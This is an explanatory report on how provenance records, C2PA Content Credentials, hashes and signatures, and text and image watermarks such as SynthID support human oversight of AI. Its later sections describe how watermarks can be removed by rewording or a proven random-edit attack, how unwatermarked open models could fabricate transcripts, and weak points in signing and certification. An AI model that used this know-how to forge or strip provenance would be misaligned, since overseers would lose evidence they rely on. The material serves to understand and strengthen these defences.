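# Provenance Infrastructure and Human Oversight of Advanced AI

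## What does knowing where evidence came from have to do with overseeing AI?

Provenance is a record of who or what made a piece of content or data, when, and what anyone changed afterwards. Human oversight of AI is people's ability to find out what an AI system did, judge it, and correct or stop it. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers built an early provenance system to certify news reports, videos and transcripts. That work grew into an open standard called C2PA.

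People who oversee AI also need to know where their evidence came from. They cannot watch everything a system does, so they rely on test results, transcripts, logs, photographs and documents. Generative AI now lets almost anyone fabricate such material at little cost.

### What overseers work from

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop. People monitor a system, assess the risks they see against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, and intervene. The system then behaves differently, and they go back to monitoring. One of its examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and gives each scan a probability score.

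A radiologist checks how the tool is doing by comparing the regions it marks with the scan itself, while a clinical safety officer tracks its false alarms and misses on a dashboard. Judging the results requires professional standards, legal limits, and records of earlier cases. The radiologist may then rewrite a report, or a clinical lead may suspend the tool for the affected conditions and inform the vendor. Correction also requires evidence, because someone has to check new outputs and logs to see whether it worked.

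*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough understanding of the system to make informed decisions (epistemic access), the ability to change what it does (causal power), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The paper finds requirements for epistemic access and causal power in the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Provenance can help only with epistemic access, so an overseer with flawless records still can't oversee a system effectively without the authority to switch it off.

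Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of picking out signals. Overseers gather cues until they have enough to act on, and their success depends on which cues are available, how good those cues are, and how well they read them. Monitoring gets worse when cues are hidden, late or scattered across systems. If a log has been forged to look complete, an overseer can reason correctly from it and still leave a dangerous system running, without the warning that a noticeable gap would have given.

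This exposure grows with distance from the system. The radiologist can see the scan. The safety officer has a summary that other people and programs compiled from many scans. A regulator, a court or a journalist may have only files that a developer or a member of the public sent in.

### Provenance, authenticity and truth

Suppose an actor playing a warehouse worker lies down beside a delivery robot, and a camera takes and signs a photograph of the scene. The signature is valid, and the record attached to the file correctly shows the camera, the date and the absence of edits, even though the scene was staged.

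Nothing is wrong with this photograph's provenance. Its authenticity, meaning whether it is what people present it as, depends on the caption. It is authentic as an unedited picture from the warehouse, but not as a picture of an accident. The claim that the robot knocked somebody down is false. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, observe that staging complicated trust in photographs long before AI did. They add that a valid credential can document how somebody produced a file without verifying that the event in it occurred. Provenance is evidence for authenticity, sometimes strong evidence, but it helps us judge whether a claim is true only if we also ask who made the record and why.

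### Signing and checking a report

Suppose a testing laboratory's report on an AI system includes the sentence "The system failed 31 of 400 safety tests." The laboratory wants readers to be able to tell whether anyone has altered the file.

It begins by computing a hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the number is 256 bits long however long the report is. Two different files could share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but a good method makes such pairs impractical to find.

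The laboratory then signs the hash with a secret key, which it keeps to itself. This produces a digital signature, a value that anyone with the matching public key can use to check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. The laboratory sends out the report and the signature together.

Someone who wants a better result changes 31 to 11, a single character, and passes the report on with the original signature. A reader's software computes the hash of the file it received and gets a completely different number from the laboratory's. It tests the signature against that number with the laboratory's public key, and the check fails. The forger cannot make a new valid signature without the secret key. The failed check does not reveal which character changed or whether the change mattered, since correcting a spelling mistake would also have broken the signature.

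All this depends on the reader having the right public key, since anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be the laboratory. Readers therefore rely on a certificate, which is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device. The reader's software accepts certificates only from issuers on its trust list. If a thief copies the laboratory's secret key, the issuer revokes the certificate, announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer. Young and colleagues stress that operators of checking tools must also update their trust lists as incidents come to light.

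After a stolen signing key is revoked, readers need a way to tell the honest reports the laboratory signed before the theft from forgeries, which the thief can backdate. A trusted timestamp provides one. An independent time service signs the hash of the report and its signature together with the current date and time, which proves that they existed by then. Readers can keep accepting reports timestamped before the theft.

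A successful check shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the laboratory was honest. If the laboratory ran 500 tests and left out the hundred most embarrassing ones, its signature on the shortened report would still be valid. Young and colleagues write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". How much to believe the content depends on how much the reader trusts the signer. Omissions are an even harder problem, because a signature on one report gives no information about reports the laboratory never released. Tamper-evident logs help somewhat by making later deletions from a series of records detectable, but they cannot recover an event that nobody recorded.

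### How much online content is AI-made

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent measurement, covers text from 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, across 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran detection software over the pages and corrected for its mistakes. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be an error because there was almost no AI text. They measured misses on collections of text whose origin was already known. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 held text that AI had written or revised, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 32.8% among English-only pages and 5.8% on .gov pages.

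The results depend heavily on the corrections. In a non-English test set, the main detector caught only 36% of the AI text, which came from 2023-era models. The second detector did barely better than chance on real web pages. The sample also leaves out pages behind a login, much of social media, and anything with fewer than 500 characters of text.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the figure much lower in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They used the same archive and the same main detector but didn't correct for its errors. Missed AI text explains only part of the difference. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector catches about 72% of fully AI-written English, and dividing 10% by 0.72 gives 14%, still less than half of 32.8%. The choice of threshold probably matters more. The detector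 flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in Visokay and colleagues' sample, while Pew reports about 1% for its own early samples.

Much of the web is also old. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew found signs of AI authorship in 35%, though only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and those are not a random subset. Graphite, a marketing agency, counts about half of new English-language articles in early 2026 as primarily AI-generated. All of these figures are far below the 90% of online content that Europol estimated AI would generate by 2026, in a 2022 report cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

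Nothing so broad exists for imagery. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 for words connected with public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They judged 43 of them, or 11%, to be deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated images and video that would falsely appear authentic. Because of the keywords, this figure applies to risky subjects rather than to whole platforms. It is probably too low even for those subjects, because the team counted only clear cases. In the full sample of 500, five posts that the team had left undecided or judged unmanipulated carried a platform's AI label.

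None of these numbers measures deception. An AI-edited page may be entirely accurate, and Wu and colleagues warn that how often people misuse current image generators cannot be measured from public reporting.

### The argument for provenance infrastructure

The case for making provenance a part of AI oversight has three premises:

1. Oversight needs evidence that people can tell from fabrication.
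2. AI makes fabrication cheap, and it makes inspection by eye or ear unreliable.
3. Only recorded and checkable origin fills the gap.

So oversight needs provenance infrastructure: the shared standards, keys, trust lists and checking software that let strangers verify where a record came from.

Premise 1 nearly restates what monitoring is, although a cautious overseer can sometimes suspend a system on suspicion alone. Experiments support premise 2. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video. The viewers were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised only 43% of the clips that a model had generated from a text description. They also mistook real footage for AI 36% of the time. Such errors add to the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains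 by calling genuine evidence fake. The paper reports a general bias towards assuming AI, but its averages suggest a slight bias the other way, since viewers took AI clips for real about 43% of the time. The paper also cites work by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners accepted a cloned voice as the real person's in roughly 80% of cases.

Photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, gave similar results. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found that 136 lay participants judged 64.8% of them correctly, and did no better than chance on the two strongest of six image generators. Four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never called a real photograph fake, but on average the models caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the two strongest generators. The participants in both experiments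 were untrained and saw each item without the context an investigator would normally have, so the scores probably understate what a professional could do. However, newer generators have come out since, which would tend to lower the scores.

Wu and colleagues describe image services that render readable notices, invoices and screenshots and let a user repair flaws through conversation. A model that runs on the user's own hardware has no charge per image. Inspection by eye never protected logs and transcripts well, because they are plain text and anyone with access to the file could always change a line. AI adds the ability to write thousands of false entries that agree with one another.

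Premise 3 is the most disputed, mainly because of the word "only". Wu and colleagues want independent corroboration as well as authenticated records. For example, an accounts department that receives a screenshot of a payment can look up the transaction. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, suggests that people working together may still spot what individuals miss. Tan and colleagues found that humans and AI models made largely unrelated mistakes, and they argue for combining trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance. A regulator might also run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's records.

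A defender of the premise can reply that several of these alternatives are themselves forms of provenance. The transaction record settles the matter because the accountants know the bank made it, and the regulator trusts its own test results because it produced them. Corroboration also weakens when one person can fabricate all the corroborating items. Wu and colleagues point out that current generators can keep a face or document template consistent across a series of invented scenes.

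The critic can reply that if a phone call to the bank is enough to make an origin checkable, premise 3 may well be true, but it no longer supports a conclusion about signatures and trust lists. Much then depends on whether phone calls, site visits and repeated tests can in practice keep up when evidence arrives in bulk and from strangers.

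## How does a Content Credential record a file's history?

A Content Credential is a signed record of where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards. It usually travels inside the file, so someone who receives a photograph can check its recorded history without contacting the sender. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops the open standard for these records.

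### Origins and versions

C2PA combined two earlier projects. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which worked to record the history of digital media, and Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which dealt with disinformation in news. C2PA's news archive dates the founding to 22 February 2021 and lists Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as founders. The coalition released a draft standard that September and the first full specification in January 2022. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026.

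In January 2024, version 2.0 of the C2PA technical specification introduced a default trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software (C2PA, 2026). A credential therefore normally identifies the camera or editing program that signed it, not the photographer.

Version 2.3 is dated December 2025 in the version history and 5 January 2026 on the specification's cover. The announcement from C2PA (2026) is dated 9 February but describes the version as "recently published". The cover date is probably the best one for the finished text. Version 2.3 added support for live video and for plain text, where the record is a run of invisible characters. It also added more specific descriptions of edits, such as resizing, and let programs record which version of the standard they had followed.

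Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a critical security analysis, that version 2.4 came out in April 2026. They say that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but that 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.4 was still current in July 2026.

### Inside a manifest

Suppose a photographer with a signing camera takes a picture of a driverless taxi stopped across a tram line. The camera writes a manifest, the block of signed data that holds a Content Credential.

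A Content Credential starts with assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. One contains the camera's make and settings, another a small preview image, and another a hash of the picture. An actions assertion records what the device or program did. Every standard manifest must include either "created" or "opened" among its actions, so a reader can tell whether the recorded history begins with this file or continues from an earlier one. An AI image generator would also use an assertion to record that a model made the picture.

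The camera then hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in a claim, the structure that gathers the assertions together. It signs only the claim. With H for the hash function, a1 to an for the assertions, and minor fields left out:

```
claim     = [ H(a1), H(a2), ..., H(an) ]
signature = Sign(camera's secret key, claim)
timestamp = Sign(time service's secret key, H(signature) + time)
```

One signature is enough to protect all the assertions. If somebody edits the camera settings, that assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also update the hash in the claim, the signature fails.

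The claim lists "created" and "gathered" assertions separately. The standard attributes created assertions to the signer, while gathered ones come from other sources, such as a person typing. A caption like "Robotaxi blocks tram for 40 minutes" belongs in the gathered list, and the signature shows only that the caption was there at signing. An investigator who overlooked this could mistake a photographer's remark for a camera measurement.

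The signature comes with the signer's certificate and any intermediate certificates that link it to an issuer on the trust list. C2PA (2025) names preferring existing standards as a key design goal, and the certificates use X.509, the format that also secures websites.

A trusted timestamp is optional, but without one the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or is revoked. A camera without a network connection cannot get a trusted timestamp because it cannot reach a time service. It can record the time on its own clock, but validators don't use that time to decide whether the certificate was valid.

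### Tying the record to the file

The hash of the picture ties the manifest to this particular file. But the manifest contains the hash and sits inside the file, so a hash of the whole file would have to cover itself.

The standard solves this by leaving the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. Suppose the manifest occupies bytes 2,001 to 42,000 of a 5,000,000-byte photograph. The camera reserves that space, hashes the first 2,000 bytes together with everything from byte 42,001 onwards, and records the reserved bytes as an exclusion range. It then signs the claim and writes the finished manifest into the reserved space. To prevent attackers from inserting data, C2PA advises developers to use a single exclusion range where possible. It also requires them to ensure that changes to excluded bytes cannot alter how software interprets the file.

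Since version 2.2, released in May 2025, exclusion ranges may also cover a file's ordinary metadata, the older unsigned notes that record details such as time and place. Golaszewski and colleagues explain exclusion as a privacy measure, since it lets a photographer delete a location later without breaking the signature. But it also lets anyone else replace the location without breaking the signature. The researchers tested Google's Pixel 10 Pro and found that it put its GPS data in an excluded range. They would instead protect the whole file and use additional signatures to handle deletions.

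C2PA recommends that the hash cover ordinary metadata where possible. Even when it does, the standard holds the signer responsible for a location only if it appears in a created assertion. A created assertion is therefore the place to look for the taxi's coordinates.

### Links to earlier versions

A program that edits a file leaves the old manifest in place and adds a new one. The new manifest has an ingredient assertion, which points to the old manifest and includes a hash that would expose later tampering with the old manifest. A montage has several ingredients, and their manifests all go into the new file. If one of the source pictures had no credentials, the program can still list it as an ingredient, but the recorded history of that part starts with the montage. The last manifest in the file, called the active manifest, describes the file's current state.

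Later programs can also redact an earlier manifest by removing an assertion, such as a location. The new claim must list what they removed, so readers can see that a metadata assertion is missing but not what was in it. The camera's signature remains valid because the camera signed a list of hashes, and that list is still complete. The standard forbids redacting the record of actions or the hash that ties a manifest to its file.

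### What a validator checks

A validator is software that checks a Content Credential and reports the result. The standard does not fix the order of every check, but validation goes roughly as follows.

1. The validator finds the manifests in the file and selects the active one. If the file contains none, it may contain an address for a manifest stored elsewhere.
2. It tests the signature on the claim with the public key in the signer's certificate.
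3. It checks the signer by following the certificates to an issuer on its trust list and using the timestamp to decide whether the certificate was in force. It may also look for a revocation, though Golaszewski and colleagues point out that the standard makes this optional.
4. It hashes each assertion, compares the results with the claim, and checks the ingredients.
5. It hashes the file, skips the excluded ranges, and compares the result with the hash in the active manifest.

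C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives plain meanings for the results a user may see:

- **Trusted** means that the credential is intact and the signer is on the C2PA trust list.
- **Valid** means that neither the credential nor the content has changed since signing, but the signer may not be on the list. An impostor could have made up the name in the certificate.
- **No Content Credentials found** means that the maker didn't use a conforming tool, or that something removed the credentials along the way.

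A check can also fail, and a harmless resize is enough to cause a failure at step 5.

The specification has separate grades for the manifest and the file. If someone copies a newspaper's genuine manifest onto a different photograph, the signature still verifies and the signer is still on the trust list. Only the comparison in step 5 reveals the swap. A manifest that follows the rules on format and content but has not passed the signature checks gets a lower grade, "well-formed".

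Whether a signer counts as "trusted" depends partly on who is checking. The standard encourages validators to let users add other issuers, so a news agency can accept certificates it issues to its own photographers. The agency's validator could then accept a signer that a validator used by the public would not recognise.

C2PA advises people to be cautious about files with missing or invalid credentials. This is reasonable when a file should have credentials, such as a picture said to come straight from a camera that signs its images. Applying the advice to all files is riskier. Young and colleagues warn that people may discredit authentic media merely because it has no provenance.

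### One photograph from camera to platform

The photographer is out of network range when the taxi stops, so the camera signs its manifest without a trusted timestamp. That evening, software on a connected computer adds a timestamp in an update manifest, which is used for changes that don't alter the picture. The timestamp proves that the camera's signature existed by that evening, but not that the taxi was on the tram line that afternoon.

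Next the photographer crops and brightens the picture in an editing program. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends creating a new manifest at significant events, such as an export, and keeping the number of manifests as low as possible. On export, the program therefore adds one manifest that lists the camera's file as an ingredient and records the crop and the brightening. The manifest includes a new hash and the program's signature. The earlier manifests stay in the file.

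An edited file does not keep the camera's original pixels. Validators compare hashes only for the active manifest, because the camera's hash belongs to a picture the reader no longer has. The reader can still confirm that the camera signed a picture, but has to trust the editing program's statement that the edited version came from that picture. If the file still contains the camera's preview image, the reader can make a rough comparison. An investigator who needs more can ask the photographer for the original file and check it against the camera's signature.

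The newsroom finds that the location assertion would reveal where a witness lives and that the camera's preview image still shows a bystander whom the photographer cropped out. Its software redacts both assertions and records the redactions in an update manifest. Readers can then no longer see the location or roughly compare the preview with the published photo. If the hashed part of the file also contains the coordinates as ordinary metadata, deleting them breaks the editing program's hash, and the newsroom has to write a full new manifest. The newsroom avoids this if the coordinates are in an exclusion range, which the hash doesn't cover.

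Finally, a social media platform re-encodes the photograph to make it smaller, which changes nearly every byte. What happens to the history depends on the platform's software:

- If it discards embedded data, the whole history goes with it, and a validator finds no credentials. A hidden watermark can sometimes lead back to a stored copy.
- If it copies the old manifest unchanged into the smaller file, the hash comparison fails and an honest photograph looks altered.
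- If it supports the standard fully, it checks the newsroom's file, lists it as an ingredient, records the resizing and signs the result. The history continues, and readers now depend on the platform as well.

A platform can also read the credential before re-encoding the picture and show a label beside it, but people who then download the picture get a file without the credential.

### Signing in a data centre and on a camera

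An AI image service can make a picture and sign it on the same servers. Its customers receive the signed picture but never touch the machine that holds the signing key. The operator controls the building and the software, can look for unusual activity, and can replace the key if something goes wrong. The servers also have a constant connection to time and revocation services.

The person who would gain from a false signature may own the camera that produces it. They can open it, change its software and keep trying for months without anyone noticing. While the camera is offline, its maker can't confirm that it is running the original software or send it a correction. Young and colleagues describe authentication methods on local devices as "difficult to secure and easy to hack".

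They conclude that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline device adds the provenance. High confidence means that, under defined conditions, someone can validate claims about a file's origin and changes with certainty. A signed photograph from an ordinary camera doesn't meet that standard, but it can still be useful evidence because a forger has to defeat the camera's protections or stage a scene, which usually takes more effort than typing a prompt.

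Young and colleagues consider secure enclaves essential for trustworthy capture. An enclave is an isolated part of a device's hardware that stores the secret key and signs with it. The rest of the device can't read the key, so someone who takes over the camera's main software can't copy it and use it elsewhere. The hardware can also provide attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. A certificate issuer can ask for this statement before giving the device a certificate.

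But protecting the key isn't enough. If the enclave signs any picture the main software passes to it, altered software can pass it a fabricated one. The protection has to cover the whole path from the image sensor to the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues report that a Nikon Z6 III, a camera already on the market, signed an AI-generated image, and that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Even with the whole path protected, a camera will still sign a photograph of an image shown on a screen.

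This is awkward for oversight because the standard is easiest to secure when a large AI company labels its own output, and hardest when a witness photographs something an AI system did in the street. Young and colleagues expect more and more content to come from offline devices.

### The conformance programme and assurance levels

Because any developer can say that a product follows the standard, C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that create credentials, for validators, and for the organisations that issue signing certificates. According to C2PA's deployment guidance, the programme began on 4 June 2025, and by 14 May 2026 it had passed 54 products from 31 companies. The programme had a queue, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

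The programme has two assurance levels for products that create credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* page defines the level as an indication of how confident people can be that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, describes level 1 as more flexible and level 2 as requiring stricter, hardware-backed controls.

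C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its security design. The certificate issuer then writes a level, which may be lower than the maximum, into the signing certificate of each copy. A camera app could presumably qualify for level 2 on a phone with suitable secure hardware but only for level 1 on an older phone. Because the level is in the certificate, a validator can read it with every photograph.

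A level's value depends on how carefully someone checked the product. C2PA says companies must demonstrate correctness before it lists their products, and calls a listing an independent signal. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the product's functionality or source code. The Content Authenticity Initiative's account of the process, in which applicants are asked for diagrams and documentation, including a description of how they generate and store keys, fits at least part of this criticism. Such documents can reveal a weak design but are much less likely to reveal a programming mistake in a sound one.

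The levels also have little effect if users never see them. Products at both levels sign with certificates that lead to the C2PA trust list, so a validator can report "Trusted" for both a level 1 phone app and a level 2 camera. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show credentials from offline devices in a way that discourages people from relying too heavily on those with a low security level, but they leave the design of that display to further research.

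## How do hidden watermarks and fingerprints identify AI-made content?

A Content Credential is lost when a platform discards embedded data or someone takes a screenshot. A hidden watermark is a pattern in the words, pixels or sounds themselves, so it travels with them, and a detector can find it. A fingerprint is a compact description of the content, stored in a database rather than in the content, so that software can match similar copies later.

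Text is the hardest material to mark because people constantly copy it between files and it has no spare pixels in which to hide a pattern. The best-documented solution is SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted for its Claude models in August 2026.

### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and the choice normally depends on a random number. SynthID-Text replaces that random number with one that anyone with a secret key can recompute later.

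Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the procedure for each new token:

1. The software hashes the secret key together with the last four tokens, which gives a seed for this position.
2. From the seed it computes a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate token. The scores look random to anyone without the key, and they change with the context, so "overcast" may score 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next.
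3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The higher score wins each pair, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a new set of scores, until one token remains.

Three rounds require drawing eight candidates. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would require drawing about a billion, so the software calculates the outcome directly.

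To check a finished text, a detector repeats the first two steps at every position and averages the scores of the tokens that actually appear. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 because its author chose the words without regard to the scores, while watermarked text averages higher. Checking requires the key and the text but not the language model, so it takes little compute.

A word the model would almost never use is rarely drawn, so it has little chance of winning. With two competitors in each match, the method also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible seeds, so "overcast" comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark. DeepMind calls this version non-distortionary. Matches with more than two competitors give a stronger watermark but reduce quality somewhat. The software also skips the watermark wherever the same four tokens have already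 occurred in a response, because repeating the same bias can cause repetitive loops in the text.

DeepMind tested the non-distortionary version on live traffic to its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any measure, including grammar, correctness and helpfulness. On a small open model, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

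Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking reduces variety between answers, a drawback that ratings of single answers would not show. Because the key stays the same, the same preceding words make the same continuations more likely every time, so repeated answers to one question are more alike.

### How much text a detector needs

A single round is the simplest way to see how strong the evidence is. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, each has a score of 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring of two draws wins. Half the time, both draws produce the same word, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. In the other half, the words differ and the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, which happens in one of four such cases.

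```
same word twice:  probability 1/2, average winning score 1/2
different words:  probability 1/2, average winning score 3/4

average score = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625
```

So the mean score is 0.625 with the watermark and 0.5 without it. One choice is too few to tell the two apart, but averaging over more choices reduces chance variation. For unmarked text, the average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. With 200 choices, that is 0.035, so the expected gap of 0.125 is about 3.5 standard deviations. With 50 choices, it is 0.071, and the gap is only about 1.8 standard deviations.

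By luck, about 2 in 10,000 unmarked texts would score at least 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and about 4 in 100 would score at least 1.8. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays and treated a score of 1.8 as proof would accuse roughly 400 students. If it raised the threshold until only 1% of honest essays were flagged, it would still catch about 89% of marked texts with 200 such choices, but little more than a quarter of those with 50.

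*TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, converts SynthID-Text's scores into standard deviations and error probabilities. DeepMind's preferred detector for SynthID-Text is instead trained on examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* avoids that detector because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation, and an error rate derived mathematically is easier to defend than one that depends on a training set.

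Few choices in real writing are as open as the one between "overcast" and "grey". Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the general formula for one round, which they take from DeepMind's analysis:

```
average score = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4
```

C is the probability that two draws produce the same token. Two equally likely words give a C of 0.5 and an average score of 0.625. If one word has a 95% chance and the other 5%, C rises to 0.905 and the average score falls to 0.524. It would then take about 5,500 such choices to give the same certainty as 200 even ones. If only one word is possible each time, C is 1 and even a long text carries no signal.

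This is why the watermark is weak in factual and exact writing. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Principia" in the title of Newton's book has to be "Mathematica". Code has the same problem, although comments leave some freedom. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a letter, the watermark can exist only in the few words Claude changed. Many records of interest to AI overseers, such as test scores, commands and timestamps, also leave little choice of wording.

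Additional rounds help because each gives the detector another score for every token. Later rounds add less, since each round uses up some of the freedom in the model's choice. The full method therefore needs less text than the one-round example, but the same kinds of writing remain difficult to detect.

### The 200-token threshold

The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, a voluntary way to meet a legal duty, requires a watermark in free-form text only if the text is longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers before setting it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026).

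Even a text long enough to need a watermark may be too short for reliable detection. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a one-round version of SynthID-Text and replaced 10% of the tokens at random, as a light edit might. They set the detector to flag no more than about 1% of unmarked texts. It identified only 24% of marked 200-token texts and gave inconclusive results for about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it identified 90%.

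Changing 10% of the tokens disrupts about 41% of the scores, because each score depends on the token at that position and the four before it, and the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the earlier example, if every token were an even choice, this would reduce the distance from chance with 200 tokens from 3.5 standard deviations to about 2.1. The detector cannot tell which positions survived, so a provider that counted only those positions would overestimate how much editing its watermark can tolerate by a factor of nearly two.

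The simulation also showed the danger of calibrating a detector only on clean text. When the researchers did this and then replaced 15% of the tokens, the detector wrongly reported "not supported" for between 80% and nearly 100% of marked documents. They recommend that detectors report "inconclusive" for any text outside the conditions they were calibrated for. This warning probably applies to Gemini and Claude, but the percentages do not, because the simulation had only one round and used random substitutions.

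### What a result means for Claude's text

By late 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Output from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses tokens. The detector was in private preview, open only to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other organisations, so anyone else who wanted to check a text had to ask one of them.

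A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point. It does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, or who was using Claude. For example, if Claude translates a witness's statement, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the facts came from the witness. If Claude invented a statement and a person translated it by hand, the translation would carry no watermark from Claude.

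A negative result is weaker evidence still, because the text may be short, heavily edited or the work of another company's model, whose watermark would use a different key. Dathathri and colleagues add that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own computers. Someone fabricating transcripts could use such a model to produce text without a watermark.

### Images, sound and fingerprints

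Pictures and recordings have more room than text for a hidden pattern. A simple encoder could imperceptibly brighten some pixels and darken others in a pattern that depends on a key. A detector with the key checks whether the pixels' brightness tends to follow that pattern. As with words, each change is meaningless by itself, but the detector can combine evidence from a photograph's millions of pixels. Audio watermarks make similarly small changes that listeners do not hear. Some methods add the pattern to a finished picture, while others change how the AI model generates it.

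*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the image version of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. Google and OpenAI have both adopted SynthID for the images their models generate, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

An image watermark can usually carry a little data in addition to showing that the image is marked. It is too small to hold a full manifest, but Young and colleagues describe watermarks that contain an ID number, which a checker can use to find a stored manifest if the copy in the file is lost. Marking the same file repeatedly raises the error rate, and there are still no robust methods for purely black-and-white images. Claude's text watermark carries no identifying information, so a checker cannot use it to find a stored record.

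Unlike a watermark, which is added to the content, a fingerprint is computed from it. A simple method might shrink a photograph to an 8-by-8 grid and record whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 bits. Saving the photograph at lower quality changes its SHA-256 hash completely but may flip only two or three of those 64 bits, so software can look for fingerprints that nearly match. Platforms already use this technique to find copies of known child abuse images and copyrighted videos.

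A fingerprint can identify only content that is already in the database. An AI company could store a fingerprint for every image it generates, but a new fake made elsewhere would have no match. Different pictures can also produce the same fingerprint, by accident or because somebody altered one to match the other, and small edits that change a picture's meaning may not change its fingerprint. Young and colleagues therefore want a person to review matches when the stakes are high. That requires storing small copies of the images as well as the fingerprints, which is much more expensive.

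The nearest equivalent for text is a record of everything a model has written, which investigators could search for a disputed passage. Dathathri and colleagues object that this requires storing every conversation, which raises privacy concerns.

### Removing and forging watermarks

Editing can weaken a watermark even when the editor isn't trying to remove it. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark, but replacing every word will. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thinks moderate to severe rewording by a different model would be enough to remove it. He adds that this could make the text worse, because a person without the key doesn't know which words carry the pattern and has to change many of them.

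Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark could withstand a determined opponent. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the quality of the content. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, and at the very least copying and pasting. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

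- **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a prompt and a response, the attacker can tell whether a changed version is as good as the original.
- **The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality.** Enough of these changes in succession must also be able to reach a wide range of other good responses.

In the proof, an attacker keeps making small random changes to a watermarked response and rejects any that lower its quality. To avoid frequent false alarms, a watermark detector can flag only a small fraction of the good responses to a prompt. After enough changes, the attacker therefore has, with high probability, a good response without the watermark. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

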